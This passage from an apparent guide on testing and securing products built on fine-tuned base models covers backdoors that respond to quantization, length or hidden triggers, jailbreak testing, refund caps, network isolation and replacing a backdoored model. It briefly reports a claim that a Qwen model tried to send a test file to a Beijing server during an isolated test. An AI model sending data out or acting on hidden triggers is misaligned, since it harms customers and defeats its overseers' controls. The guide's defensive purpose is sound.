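| 5. Fine-tune this model and a second base model, then compare them | 12 | $6 | Faults that come from one base model | Faults the two share |
| 6. Make the compressed copy for customers and repeat the tests | 10 | $2 | Conversion errors, behaviour activated by quantization | Triggers nobody tries |
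| 7. Try to misuse the finished product | 8 | $2 | Jailbreaks, excessive permissions | Attacks the team doesn't think of |

The total is 58 hours and $35, or about $4,400 including wages, of which computing is less than 1 per cent. Most of the time goes on reading answers, because 1,000 answers at 30 seconds each take more than eight hours. Another language model could grade them more cheaply, but someone would have to check a sample of its grades.

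Past customer messages are a good source of test prompts. The company should add paired prompts to test for bias, and some very long conversations in case a backdoor responds to length. If customers write in several languages, the prompts should cover all of them.

The weight scan is the easiest check to postpone. Its 12 hours of processor time are a cautious guess, and a small company may struggle to interpret an alarm. If the weights come directly from a well-known developer and the assistant can do little harm, the eight staff hours are better spent on the last two checks. A company with only one long day should do the first two checks and run 300 prompts on the copy that customers will use. That test also covers faults from the base model, but it won't show where they came from.

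### Limits on what the product can do

Some defects will get past all seven checks, so the company should also limit the damage a faulty model can cause. The assistant may need to look up orders and issue refunds. Ordinary software outside the model should cap the refunds, for example at $50 each and $500 a day in total. A hidden trigger that produced a refund every time would then cost at most $500 a day. The software should also use the customer's login to decide which orders the assistant can see. If the model chooses the account number, a single bad answer could expose another customer's address.

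The assistant needs access to the order database but not to the open internet. International Business Times UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* (2026) reports that Cohere, a rival AI developer, claims Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to send a test file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. One claim by a competitor is weak evidence about Qwen, but blocking unnecessary connections is worthwhile for any model. It also helps stop the surrounding software from leaking data, which can happen even if the company hosts the weights itself.

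### Hospitals, banks and rented models

Most of a hospital's extra work is testing the model on its own patients. Suppose a model detects a condition in about 90 per cent of cases. To measure that rate to within 3 percentage points for one group of patients, the hospital needs about 384 confirmed cases from that group. Five groups require 1,920 cases, which would take a specialist 160 hours to confirm at five minutes each, nearly three times as long as the small company's whole programme. The hospital should include images from every scanner it uses and repeat the test when it buys a new one. A clinician should still make the final decision, though clinicians can become too ready to accept the model's answer.

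Banks are more attractive targets for deliberate attacks, so they should not skip the weight scan. They should also not let the model make final decisions on payments and loans. Fixed rules can reject any loan above a certain share of the applicant's income, whatever the model recommends. A backdoor could still get a bad loan approved, but only within that limit. A bank can also afford to keep a second fine-tuned model, built on a different base model, tested and ready to use.

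A builder who can fine-tune only through a provider's interface can't inspect the files, scan the weights or choose the compression. For the first, second and fourth checks, the builder has to ask the provider which base model and version it uses, at what precision, with which template, and how much notice it gives before changing any of them. The other checks still work on the finished model if the provider offers a second base model for comparison.

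The provider might change something without notice, so the builder should run a fixed set of prompts every week. If a change spoils 2 per cent of answers, a set of 200 prompts has about a 98 per cent chance of producing at least one bad answer. Random variation will also spoil an occasional answer, so the builder should repeat any failed prompt several times before raising an alarm.

### Tracing and replacing a faulty base model

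Unless users had to register, an upstream developer doesn't know who downloaded its weights and can't warn them directly about a fault. Builders therefore have to follow the developer's announcements. They also need a bill of materials for each product and a list of every place where a copy of the model is running.

If the developer of the 8-billion-weight model announces that version 1.0 has a backdoor and releases a corrected version 1.1, the small company should first stop the assistant from issuing refunds, or turn it off entirely. This takes minutes if someone has prepared a switch. The company should then train a new adapter for version 1.1 on the same conversations. The old adapter may load without an error, but its corrections were fitted to version 1.0's weights.

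Because the test prompts already exist, replacement takes about 24 staff hours: four for the file checks, four for training and compression, eight for reading answers and eight for attempts at misuse. This assumes the company still has its training conversations. If it has to delete customer data after a fixed period, it should keep a set of examples with the personal details removed.

Replacing a model takes longer when it is built into a larger system. DoorDash told the committees that this could take up to six months, but that it could switch models almost at once for most other uses. A builder can shorten the delay by routing all requests through one piece of its own software, so that a new model requires changes in only one place. The builder can also rehearse the switch once a year.

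The bill of materials has to include the checkpoints that the base model was itself derived from. A third party's quantized copy has a different hash from the original, so a company that recorded only the hash of its GGUF file would find no match when it searched for the faulty checkpoint's hash.
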